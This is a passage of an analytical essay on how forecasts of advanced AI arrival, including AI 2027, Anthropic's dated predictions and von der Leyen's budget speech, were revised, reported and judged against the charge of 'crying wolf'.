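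Outsiders cannot easily settle these doubts. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

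His reason is plausible, but also convenient for a company that was weeks from going public. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, so there is no particular reason to think it slanted its conclusion. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the point that changed the forecasts most.

### The update of 10 November

Lifland and colleagues published their new forecast five days after METR's report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. The team estimated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

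They then tried several ways of projecting the new rate. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", meaning its judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated the uncertainty. Extrapolating the growth in staff's self-reported speedup gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. Requiring those runs to match a slower pace in May as well gave a later date. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, and they reached no firm conclusion about why the old model had failed.

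The forecast relies on a single, partly hidden report about one company and on extrapolations that the forecasters put together in days. It could still be right, and several of the methods point to 2027. But the team revised its forecast quickly, which suggests that it could do so again.

The team titled its post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the same post urgently called for one. The team, not a journalist, left that condition out of the title. The omission matters more than usual because if companies heed the warning and slow down, readers who remember only the title will count the result as a failed prediction.

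The press coverage was uneven. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) had a headline that translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: superhuman AI researcher may come next year". The article included the condition about a slowdown and made clear that the 80% figure was a guess. But its one-line summary said the forecast had moved five months earlier. That was how far AI's contribution had run ahead of the 2025 scenario, while Kokotajlo's own median had moved earlier by a year or more. Like a January mistake in the opposite direction, the summary measured the change from the wrong starting point.

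In the United States, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) ran in Defense One with a headline about experts who thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" fairly describes a substantial chance, and the January headline writers could have used it too. Both November headlines also present the forecasters as admitting an error. There was an error in the AI Futures Project's model, but a large update doesn't always mean that the earlier reasoning was bad.

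### Was the faster forecast justified?

Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have relied too much on benchmarks and should look at how AI performs inside the companies that build it. According to data released by OpenAI and Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam thinks the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI could do.

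Some of this gap was expected. METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the relevant code can be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges that AI 2027 predicted a gap between benchmarks and real work. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so AI would close it in under two years if task length doubled every four months. Naam's more serious claim is therefore that real-world performance is also growing more slowly. From June to October, the task length at OpenAI grew far less than the forecasts implied, and he concludes that the gap is widening.

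His figures and METR's can both be right, because they measure different things. A researcher can work much faster with an assistant that is only reliable for 15 minutes at a time, and METR found that Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant. The disagreement matters more for what comes next, because a company could only replace its researchers with AI that could handle long, messy projects. Naam's data on those projects look worst for the November forecast.

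He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR thinks AI explains most of it. Anthropic removed the evidence for METR's judgement that training compute was not the cause, as the Chinese news site ifeng.com pointed out, so outsiders cannot properly compare the two explanations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and on this question his complaint is hard to answer.

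Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, judged AI 2027 much more favourably. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), he compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. Experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

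Todd said his own forecasts had also been too slow. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but by September 2026 it had scored 94%. He ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, since events had moved at 70–90% of its pace, and noted that it had been a modal forecast, not a median. AI 2027 had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

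Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some stake in the answer, but the scores and revenues he cites are easy to check. AI 2027 is very accurate on revenue and fairly accurate on benchmarks, but very inaccurate on the unsupervised research that drives its plot, which those figures don't measure. A journalist could truthfully write that events had vindicated the scenario or refuted it, depending on which of these results they had read.

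### What changing direction says about a forecaster

A forecaster can say 2027, then 2030, then 2027 again without having made a mistake, though they may look unreliable to someone who only sees the headlines. If forecasters can already tell that next month's evidence will push their estimate up, they should raise it now. An honest estimate can therefore move either way, but its expected change is zero. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance and is waiting for a test result. Good news would raise the estimate to 60% and bad news would lower it to 20%. For 30% to be right today, good news must have a one in four chance, because a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20 is 30. The forecaster will have to revise the estimate after either result, even if 30% was right.

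Revisions to a forecast should worry a listener if they follow a predictable pattern. Kokotajlo's estimates moved later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026, and then earlier three times in a row. If each of the seven moves had been equally likely to go either way, a sequence with at most one change of direction would occur about 11% of the time. This is only weak evidence that he was slow to adjust to news in both directions, because seven moves are very few and the estimates don't all refer to the same milestone.

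In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of everyone who changed their mind in November. He argued that AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months, and that anyone who needed METR to tell them so had made an earlier mistake. This fits his worry that 2027 was becoming the baseline, because people who ignore a series of small signals tend to change their views abruptly when a large one arrives.

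A forecast can move later just because time passes, without the forecaster changing his mind. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving by January 2029 and a 63% chance by January 2033. Suppose January 2029 comes without AGI and he has learned nothing else. Half of his remaining 72% falls before early 2033, so his median would move there from the end of 2030, and a newspaper could report that he had delayed AGI by two years. This effect explains little of the movement in 2025, since he had thought AGI that year very unlikely. He attributed that movement to things going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

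Over the five years to January 2026, his expected date hardly moved and the wait halved, contrary to the joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. In November 2020 he put a 50% chance on reaching an AI "point of no return" by 2030, and in January 2026 his median for AGI was December 2030, though the two milestones are not identical.

There is little evidence about whether the revisions reduced trust in the forecasters. Marcus treated a later estimate as a collapse, but he had thought little of the scenario from the start. Todd, who was already sympathetic, thought well of it despite the revisions. On 30 September 2026, after months of headlines about delays, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to an announcement by the AI Futures Project. The January coverage had therefore not made him unwelcome in Congress, though a subcommittee may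 invite a witness because he is well known, whether or not its members believe him. To learn whether the revisions changed anyone's trust, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after they heard about them.

In 2025, the sceptic who wrote *My AI Predictions for 2027* imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. An AI 2027 author replied that all the authors also expected timelines longer than 2027. That was true at the time, and it left the sceptic with little to gloat about. Since the November update, the sceptic would have more reason to gloat, provided that no company has deliberately slowed down.

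## The charge of crying wolf, from the 2023 open letters to GPT-5

Critics were accusing AI safety advocates of crying wolf well before *AI 2027* came out. They often point to two public statements from 2023 that brought the dangers of advanced AI to a much wider audience, though neither gave a date for a catastrophe.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and almost 32,000 people have now signed the letter. Its most alarming lines are questions, including whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Its most urgent line, "That point is now", answers a remark by OpenAI that at some point it might be important to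 get independent review before training new systems. "Now" was therefore when the reviews should start, and the signatories did not say when disaster would follow without them.

Nine days later, the institute's staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they "operate under the assumption that AGI is possible and sooner than many expected", and accepted that they might be wrong. This is close to a textbook planning assumption, though they also gave reasons for believing it. But the FAQ was on a separate page, and I doubt many people who read about the letter in a newspaper looked for it.

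In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading AI scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems". Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, compared the situation to the years before COVID-19, when the public gave little thought to pandemics, and said it was "not too early" to set up safeguards. His wording suggests that he did not expect the danger to arrive within the next year.

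Two years after the pause letter, the blogger daveshap wrote in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* that "not only did the Pause fail to happen, but nothing bad happened either". He recalled the campaigners claiming that six months would be enough to study safety and avert disaster. But they had asked for "at least" six months, and the institute had warned in its FAQ that the necessary reforms would "undoubtedly take longer". Two years without a disaster would refute the letter only if its signatories had predicted that continuing development would lead to one within that time.

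He does have a point, though. Asking a whole industry to stop implies that the next few models might be dangerous enough to justify such a large request. Companies have since trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 without humanity losing control of civilisation. That should somewhat lower a listener's estimate of how dangerous those systems were, even if it is weak evidence about the next ones.

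### How a testing threshold became a prediction

Proposals to regulate AI by computing power invited a similar misreading. Regulators cannot easily tell in advance how dangerous a model will be, but developers know roughly how many arithmetic operations they will use to train it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10²⁵. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains, crossing such a threshold triggers reporting requirements, capability evaluations and incident monitoring, which are ways of finding out whether a model is dangerous.

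ABC News gave a different impression with its headline, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, which added that regulators were trying "to do the math". Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, had described the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ almost the opposite way, as a clear way to exempt many models already known to be unable to cause critical harm. Exempting the models below a threshold doesn't imply that every model above it is harmful, just as a doctor who offers cancer screening to everyone over 50 isn't predicting that they all have cancer.

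People arguing about SB 1047 often overlooked how few developers it would have affected. Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* pointed out that no open-source model came near the threshold, except possibly one Meta was planning. Even if that model had crossed the threshold, the new duties would have fallen on Meta, not on people who used or modified the model.

The more a proposal would cost, the more likely its supporters must think the harm is. Suppose that testing a model costs a thousandth of the harm it would prevent. By the cost-loss rule, testing is worthwhile if the chance of that harm exceeds 0.1%. Deleting the model would cost far more, so anyone who demands deletion must think the harm much more likely. It is therefore unfair to treat a reporting rule as a prediction of disaster, but less unfair to treat a demand for deletion as one, and some campaigners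 did make such demands.

### A search for failed predictions

In late 2024, the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose told a panel he was moderating that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing AI systems and the world had not ended. He was claiming both that advocates had made predictions that failed and that the public trusted them less as a result.

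Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' worries, looked for the failed predictions. She began with five examples of people making the accusation, including a Forbes opinion piece and a remark by Roose on his podcast, and found that none cited a specific prediction that had turned out false. The Forbes piece cited the two 2023 statements and a *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, but none of the three contains a dated forecast. Another accuser named Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in five to twenty years. She reckons nobody can fairly accuse him of crying wolf until 2043. That is too lenient, because his credibility should fall a little with each year after 2028 that such AI doesn't arrive, but the accusation was made before 2028.

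Then she asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard, though two replies embarrassed her own side.

In a 2023 report, the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned (if they pursued goals their makers did not intend). Developers would have had to pause work on any model they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". But Meta had already released Llama 2-70B, which was above the lower limit, and no catastrophe had followed. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the limit was a mistake that contributed to a crying-wolf effect, but she did not count it as a failed prediction. I think she was right on both points. The report's "could" and "if" keep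 it from being a forecast, but a reader who knew that people were already using such models at home had good reason to doubt the Future Society's judgement.

The other was about Stop AI, a civil resistance group. According to one reply, the group had claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked a rapid takeoff ending in extinction, and had demanded that companies delete them all. It had later removed the claim from its website, according to the same reply. Hastings-Woodhouse could not verify this, but it would not have surprised her, and she considered it the clearest case of crying wolf that anyone sent her. She asked critics not to judge a whole movement by its fringe.

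People also brought up GPT-2, the 2019 model that OpenAI supposedly considered too dangerous to release. OpenAI had delayed it for fear of misinformation and similar misuse, which is a much smaller worry than human extinction.

A call on Twitter is a weak way to show that something does not exist. Fewer than 10,000 people saw hers, and she acknowledged that her followers were disproportionately from her own side of the debate. The silence of the original accusers is better evidence, because a critic who knew of a spectacular failed prediction would surely have linked to it to win the argument.

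She admitted that her standard was also high. It excluded vague talk of doom, which may be what annoys people most. When a commenter on her findings complained about an anonymous account that posts alarming summaries of AI research, she conceded that her definition might be too pedantic and miss the spirit of the complaint. People who hear after every launch that we might all die soon can feel misled even if nobody gave them a date.

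Yudkowsky is a hard case for this reason. He has repeatedly refused to say when he expects AI to become catastrophic, which Hastings-Woodhouse thought was either to his credit or an enormous cop-out, depending on one's perspective. But Human Progress, a site that celebrates human achievement, quotes him giving children conceived in 2022 "a fair chance" of "living to see kindergarten". (Human Progress puts "only" before "a fair chance", but outside the quotation marks.) Most of those children will start kindergarten around 2028, so the remark has not been proved wrong yet, and giving them a fair chance of surviving is far from predicting certain death. Still, most parents would find the remark more frightening than a median of 2031, and they will remember it if their children start school as normal.

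### A product launch as the test

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had boasted that the model felt like an expert with a PhD in every subject and had made him feel "useless relative to the AI". Users found bugs, and OpenAI abruptly cut off the older models that many users liked, then reversed the decision. GPT-5 set records on benchmarks, but many people thought it was worse in daily use. On launch day, Marcus credited it with "good progress on many fronts" in *GPT-5 hot take* but saw no giant leap.

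Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted his post in full. He said the doomers had predicted that the leading AI would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, five American companies kept overtaking one another with models of similar ability but different strengths. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

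But by August 2025, none of the dates that AI 2027 had given for AGI, or for the dramatic steps towards it, had passed. Close competition at that point is about what one would expect in the scenario's gradual early years, whether or not a takeoff comes later. Sacks's argument is stronger against anyone who thought that one company might race ahead at any moment, since each month without this happening is slight evidence against that view.

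GPT-5 should have done little to change a warner's credibility. Suppose a warner had given AGI a 3% chance of arriving by August 2025, and a sceptic had given it no chance. When AGI did not arrive, a listener who had thought the two equally likely to be right should have lowered their confidence in the warner from 50% to about 49%.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* (2025) that GPT-5 was almost exactly on the existing trend. If it had fallen far below that trend, longer timelines would have been reasonable. OpenAI had released several intermediate models since GPT-4, so users had already seen most of the improvement. Mowshowitz also quoted a commenter who observed that judging progress by GPT-5 depended on which model OpenAI gave that name. OpenAI could have used it four months earlier for its previous reasoning model, o3, or saved it for an unreleased model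 that had just reached gold-medal standard at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. Either choice would have changed how "GPT-5" was received without changing the technology.

Sacks could have cited some evidence against AI 2027 that summer. Progress was running somewhat behind its scenario, and Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for AGI's arrival later at about this time. His revision was a reasonable response to slightly disappointing news, which is far from being "proven wrong".

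Mowshowitz thought Krishnan's statement could be defended if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But on that reading, Krishnan had refuted a view that almost nobody held, since Mowshowitz knew of essentially no one whose median forecast for AGI had been 2025 or earlier. He compared the critics to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great war is rising and declares in 1911 that the danger was imaginary. The comparison explains the mistake well, but it favors those who gave the warning, because we know that war came in 1914 and plenty of people have warned of wars that never came.

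Marcus wrote a *New York Times* article headlined "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking". According to Mowshowitz, Marcus himself estimated that AGI was 8 to 15 years away, which from 2025 means 2033 to 2040. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had a median forecast of 2033 that summer. They may define AGI differently, but their forecasts were much closer than the headline suggests. Mowshowitz complained that the article gave no timeline, so its readers could not have guessed that Marcus thought AGI might be only eight years off.

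Later accounts tended to quote Sacks's verdict without his own qualification that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) had included it. In late 2026, METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress. That falls short of one company leaving all the others far behind, but it is closer to the self-improvement Sacks described than anything he could see in August 2025.

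### Does the case depend on AGI being close?

In December 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published interviews by the journalist Garrison Lovely with leading figures in AI safety. He spoke to 20 people for the article, which he introduced in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* on his site Obsolete. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They were also frustrated that some people in power were pushing policy against their cause.

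Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, feared that short timelines were setting up a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment" that would also discredit people who were concerned about AI but had never given a date. Ord described this spillover, and David Krueger, an AI researcher, had already experienced it. He found that people who learned he was worried about AI assumed he also held other views, such as that dangerous systems were very near. If nothing dramatic happens by the end of 2027, those people may conclude that he was wrong, even though he never made that prediction.

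*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), an academic paper from the same month, is an example. Its abstract describes two works as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. One is *AI 2027*, which has an ending in which people survive. The other is a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the abstract omits the condition stated in its title.

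Kokotajlo told Lovely that he had expected critics like Sacks and Krishnan, and called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a standard AI textbook, disputed their premise, saying that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence".

Russell's logic is right. If people build machines more capable than themselves without knowing how to control them, the danger is the same in 2030 as in 2060. The urgency depends on whether the machines will arrive before the safety work is finished. If that work takes 25 years, people who expect AGI in 30 have to start soon. Toner similarly argued that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be an enormous deal and that many people should be working on it. The extinction statement also supports Russell, since he and hundreds of others could sign it whatever their timelines.

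His claim is less accurate as a description of how people have campaigned. The institute's staff consulted Russell when they wrote the pause letter, and they defended it by saying that AGI might come "sooner than many expected". *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Matteo Wong's August 2025 article in the *Atlantic*, quoted Soares as saying "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. In the same article, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, estimated that we were "two years away from something we could lose control over". Neither statement would have much force without its claim about time. People can also check Tegmark's in August 2027, although "could" makes it harder to prove wrong.

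Imminence matters more for some proposals than for others. A government can fund safety research or require companies to report accidents without deciding whether AGI is 5 or 25 years away, but it needs a stronger reason to stop the industry this year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that a median forecast of 15 years instead of 6 makes little difference to what people should do. But he thinks strategy should perhaps change substantially if the chance of fully automating AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. So campaigners for emergency measures often rely on imminence and can't drop it from their argument when a date starts to look doubtful.

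### Looking for the damage

Commentators expected GPT-5 to make officials complacent. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would come to believe a slowdown was inevitable and feel less urgency about preparing. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that Washington was "rapidly deciding" that AGI was no longer a worry, and he blamed people who found that conclusion convenient. The statements by Sacks and Krishnan suggest that both articles were partly right about the White House, but don't show that either official had trusted the warnings before August.

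Laws are a better test than statements, but the evidence from them is mixed. The month after GPT-5's launch, California enacted SB 53, which Lovely calls the first major American AI safety bill. He also found new interest in AGI risk among some members of Congress. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Congress declined to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 President Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order.

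That order was a setback for people who wanted regulation, but it is hard to blame on failed predictions. Trump had already signed an order removing barriers to AI development in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 and more than two months before *AI 2027*. Sacks also wanted light regulation for other reasons. He thought competition would help America win the AI race, and he feared an alliance of corporate and state power more than runaway AI. The disappointment over GPT-5 gave him a new argument for a policy the administration had already adopted. He would probably have opposed strict rules even if everyone who warned about AI had attached careful probabilities to their dates.

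Outside government, there is little sign that people stopped listening. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter, although it asks for much more. In December 2025, *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Catholic, evangelical and Baptist leaders were increasingly urging caution. After Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone, Fortune (2026) wrote in September 2026 that an AI warning had "truly gone mainstream" for the first time.

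None of this measures trust. People may sign a statement because they fear for their jobs, and many of the religious leaders were worried about family life. The Center for AI Safety cited a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, but that figure measures fear of AI, not trust in the people warning about it. Coxon might also have had an even larger audience if nobody had ever named 2027. Researchers can compare places with many false weather alarms to places with few, but they have no comparison group that heard only well-qualified warnings about AI.

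The record does provide evidence against Roose's broader suggestion that repeated warnings had worn the audience out. If the public had grown tired of them by late 2024, it should have been harder to interest in 2026, but it seems to have been easier. The most likely explanation is that AI kept improving in ways people could see, whereas the villagers in the fable had no such evidence between alarms.

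Marcus thinks the warnings did harm for the opposite reason, that people believed them. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that claims of imminent AGI made AI companies far more powerful than they deserved. Eventually, he writes, the government believed the claims too and tried to seize the technology. He still wants much more work on safety, and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". His complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody listens to doomers any more, although one official could have dismissed the warnings while another took them as advertising. It is also hard to tell how much the warnings added to the companies' power, since investors were hearing the same promises from the companies and could see their revenue growing quickly.

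## Company forecasts that officials repeated

Officials and investors heard about imminent AGI from AI companies as well as campaigners, and at least one company plainly predicted it. In early 2025, Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave several dates for "powerful AI", which they define as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use every tool available to a person working at a computer, and can work through a task for days or weeks. They also call it "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

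The table lists their statements in order. Ord quotes the January and February ones in his Forethought essay. The March ones come from Anthropic's (2025) advice to the White House science office and from its post announcing that advice. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt discussed how likely several of these wordings make the event sound. The last column uses his readings for the March statements, and its other entries are rougher readings.

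| Date | Wording | Deadline | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026" | none | possible |
| January 2025, Amodei | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | end of 2027 | the likeliest period, perhaps over 50% |
| February 2025, Amodei | "Possibly by 2026 or 2027" | end of 2027 | well under 50%, or unstated |
| February 2025, Amodei | "almost certainly no later than 2030" | end of 2030 | about 95% |
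| March 2025, submission | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | end of 2027 | perhaps 25% |
| March 2025, submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 | perhaps 80% |
| March 2025, announcement | "we expect", in "late 2026 or early 2027" | first half of 2027 | over 50% |

Amodei's "most likely" could mean a chance above 50%, or only that he thought 2026–2027 was more likely than any other period. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was a "most likely" date in the second sense.

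The change in March is harder to excuse. Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI "could emerge" by the end of 2027, then told the public that it expected powerful AI by early 2027. The public forecast was both more confident and earlier. Anthropic attributed it to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that there were "ways it could take much longer". Anthropic itself, rather than a journalist, left out that caveat.

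The weaker wordings don't contradict the stronger ones. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely can truthfully say either that it could happen or that they expect it, but someone who thinks it is 25% likely can truthfully say only that it could happen. A listener therefore learns more about what Anthropic believed from "we expect", provided whoever wrote the announcement chose the words carefully.

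Amodei's riskiest claim was about 2030. If "possibly" meant 25% by the end of 2027 and "almost certainly" meant 95% by the end of 2030, he gave a 70% chance that powerful AI would arrive in the three years between. A listener might have started out equally confident in Amodei and in a sceptic who gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it doesn't arrive by then, that listener's confidence in Amodei should fall from 50% to about 9%. As of November 2026, "late 2026" has begun, but none of the deadlines has passed.

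### Making the prediction testable

Greenblatt gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all. In autumn 2025 it was the only AI company he knew of with an official AGI timeline, and co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed in September that its view was roughly unchanged. But "powerful AI" was too vague a term to judge the prediction by, so Greenblatt worked out what such AI would be able to do. It could run AI research with virtually no human help. In most relevant scientific fields, it could take over nearly all of a given company's research that people can do remotely. It could also do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs.

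If AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as clearly false. This gives Anthropic extra time, since he takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company kept its best system private.

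To get an answer sooner, he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. On that schedule, AI would make a company's research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September. It would do nearly all of their work by December, and nearly all AI research by February 2027.

Greenblatt thought this was about 6% likely. He expected AI in December 2026 to be closer to where the schedule put it in March 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take them nearly a day. METR's trend suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour test tasks half the time. He guessed that the equivalent length for real engineering tasks inside a company was about half that. To replace engineers altogether, AI would also have to beat the best of them at the hardest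 tasks, and it often takes AI more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them. Because research depends on much besides engineering, he estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

In eighteen months, AI had gone from hardly being able to do software engineering on its own to doing it fairly well, and he had some sympathy for the objection that another eighteen months might be enough to automate it completely. This made him less certain. But even if AI completely automated engineering by the end of 2026, he would still have thought powerful AI by early 2027 less likely than not.

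Some of his forecasts were too slow. He thought AI companies would be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure in July 2026. METR estimated by May 2026 that one Anthropic model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, and the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace that it reported in November also exceeds what he forecast for the year. Yet Anthropic's staff were still mostly using AI as an assistant, and it would have to take over their engineering by December to meet the schedule.

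Greenblatt had planned to raise his 6% to perhaps 15% if events kept to the schedule until June 2026. So AI can advance considerably faster than he expected without making Anthropic's date likely.

Suppose a listener considers Anthropic's and Greenblatt's forecasts equally credible, and powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027. If Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 50% chance, the listener's confidence in the company should fall from 50% to 35%, or to 44% if it meant a 25% chance. Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from a single miss, since a 50% forecast is often wrong. But he thought it very important for those who made the prediction to admit the miss and change their views.

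### How a date reached the European Commission

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used an AI forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. She said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that the EU commits 90% of its budget in advance. During the last budget negotiations, she recalled, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She concluded that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget.

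Her confident forecast was odd because she was arguing that technology is hard to forecast. She could have told the conference that estimates had moved from 2050 to possibly within a few years, and her case for flexibility would have been just as good.

Others then made von der Leyen's claim stronger. She had said "approach", but TechCentral.ie reported that AI "will reach human-levels of reasoning in 2026", and Lifeboat Foundation made a similar change in its title, *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026*. Combs (2025) quoted her accurately, but the headline, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, referred to superintelligence, which she had not mentioned in the speech.

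The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind her statement. The Commission answered about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three were Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, computing's top prize.

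On 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). In their letter, they called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and warned that repeating them undermined Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge (main text reproduced by the blogger peberanek in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). Within a week, more than 200 people had signed it. The letter named only the three executives as her sources and left out Bengio, the one academic on the list, which made the Commission's evidence look more commercial than it was.

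The scientists were right that chief executives' remarks are poor evidence for a budget speech, and that the Commission should have looked for independent estimates. Their description of the forecasts as baseless hype looks less accurate now. In Todd's later comparison, company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Amodei's financial interest is a reason to discount his forecast, but he had also seen unreleased models that the signatories had not.

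The Commission's list does not prove that the speech relied on Amodei's dates. If it did, von der Leyen turned the first year of his window into the expected year, though "approach human reasoning" also describes a much less capable AI than a country of geniuses. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that someone had used ChatGPT to generate at least one link in the Commission's reply. If so, officials may have looked for some of their sources only after the ICCL asked, and the list would not be reliable evidence of what the speechwriters had read.

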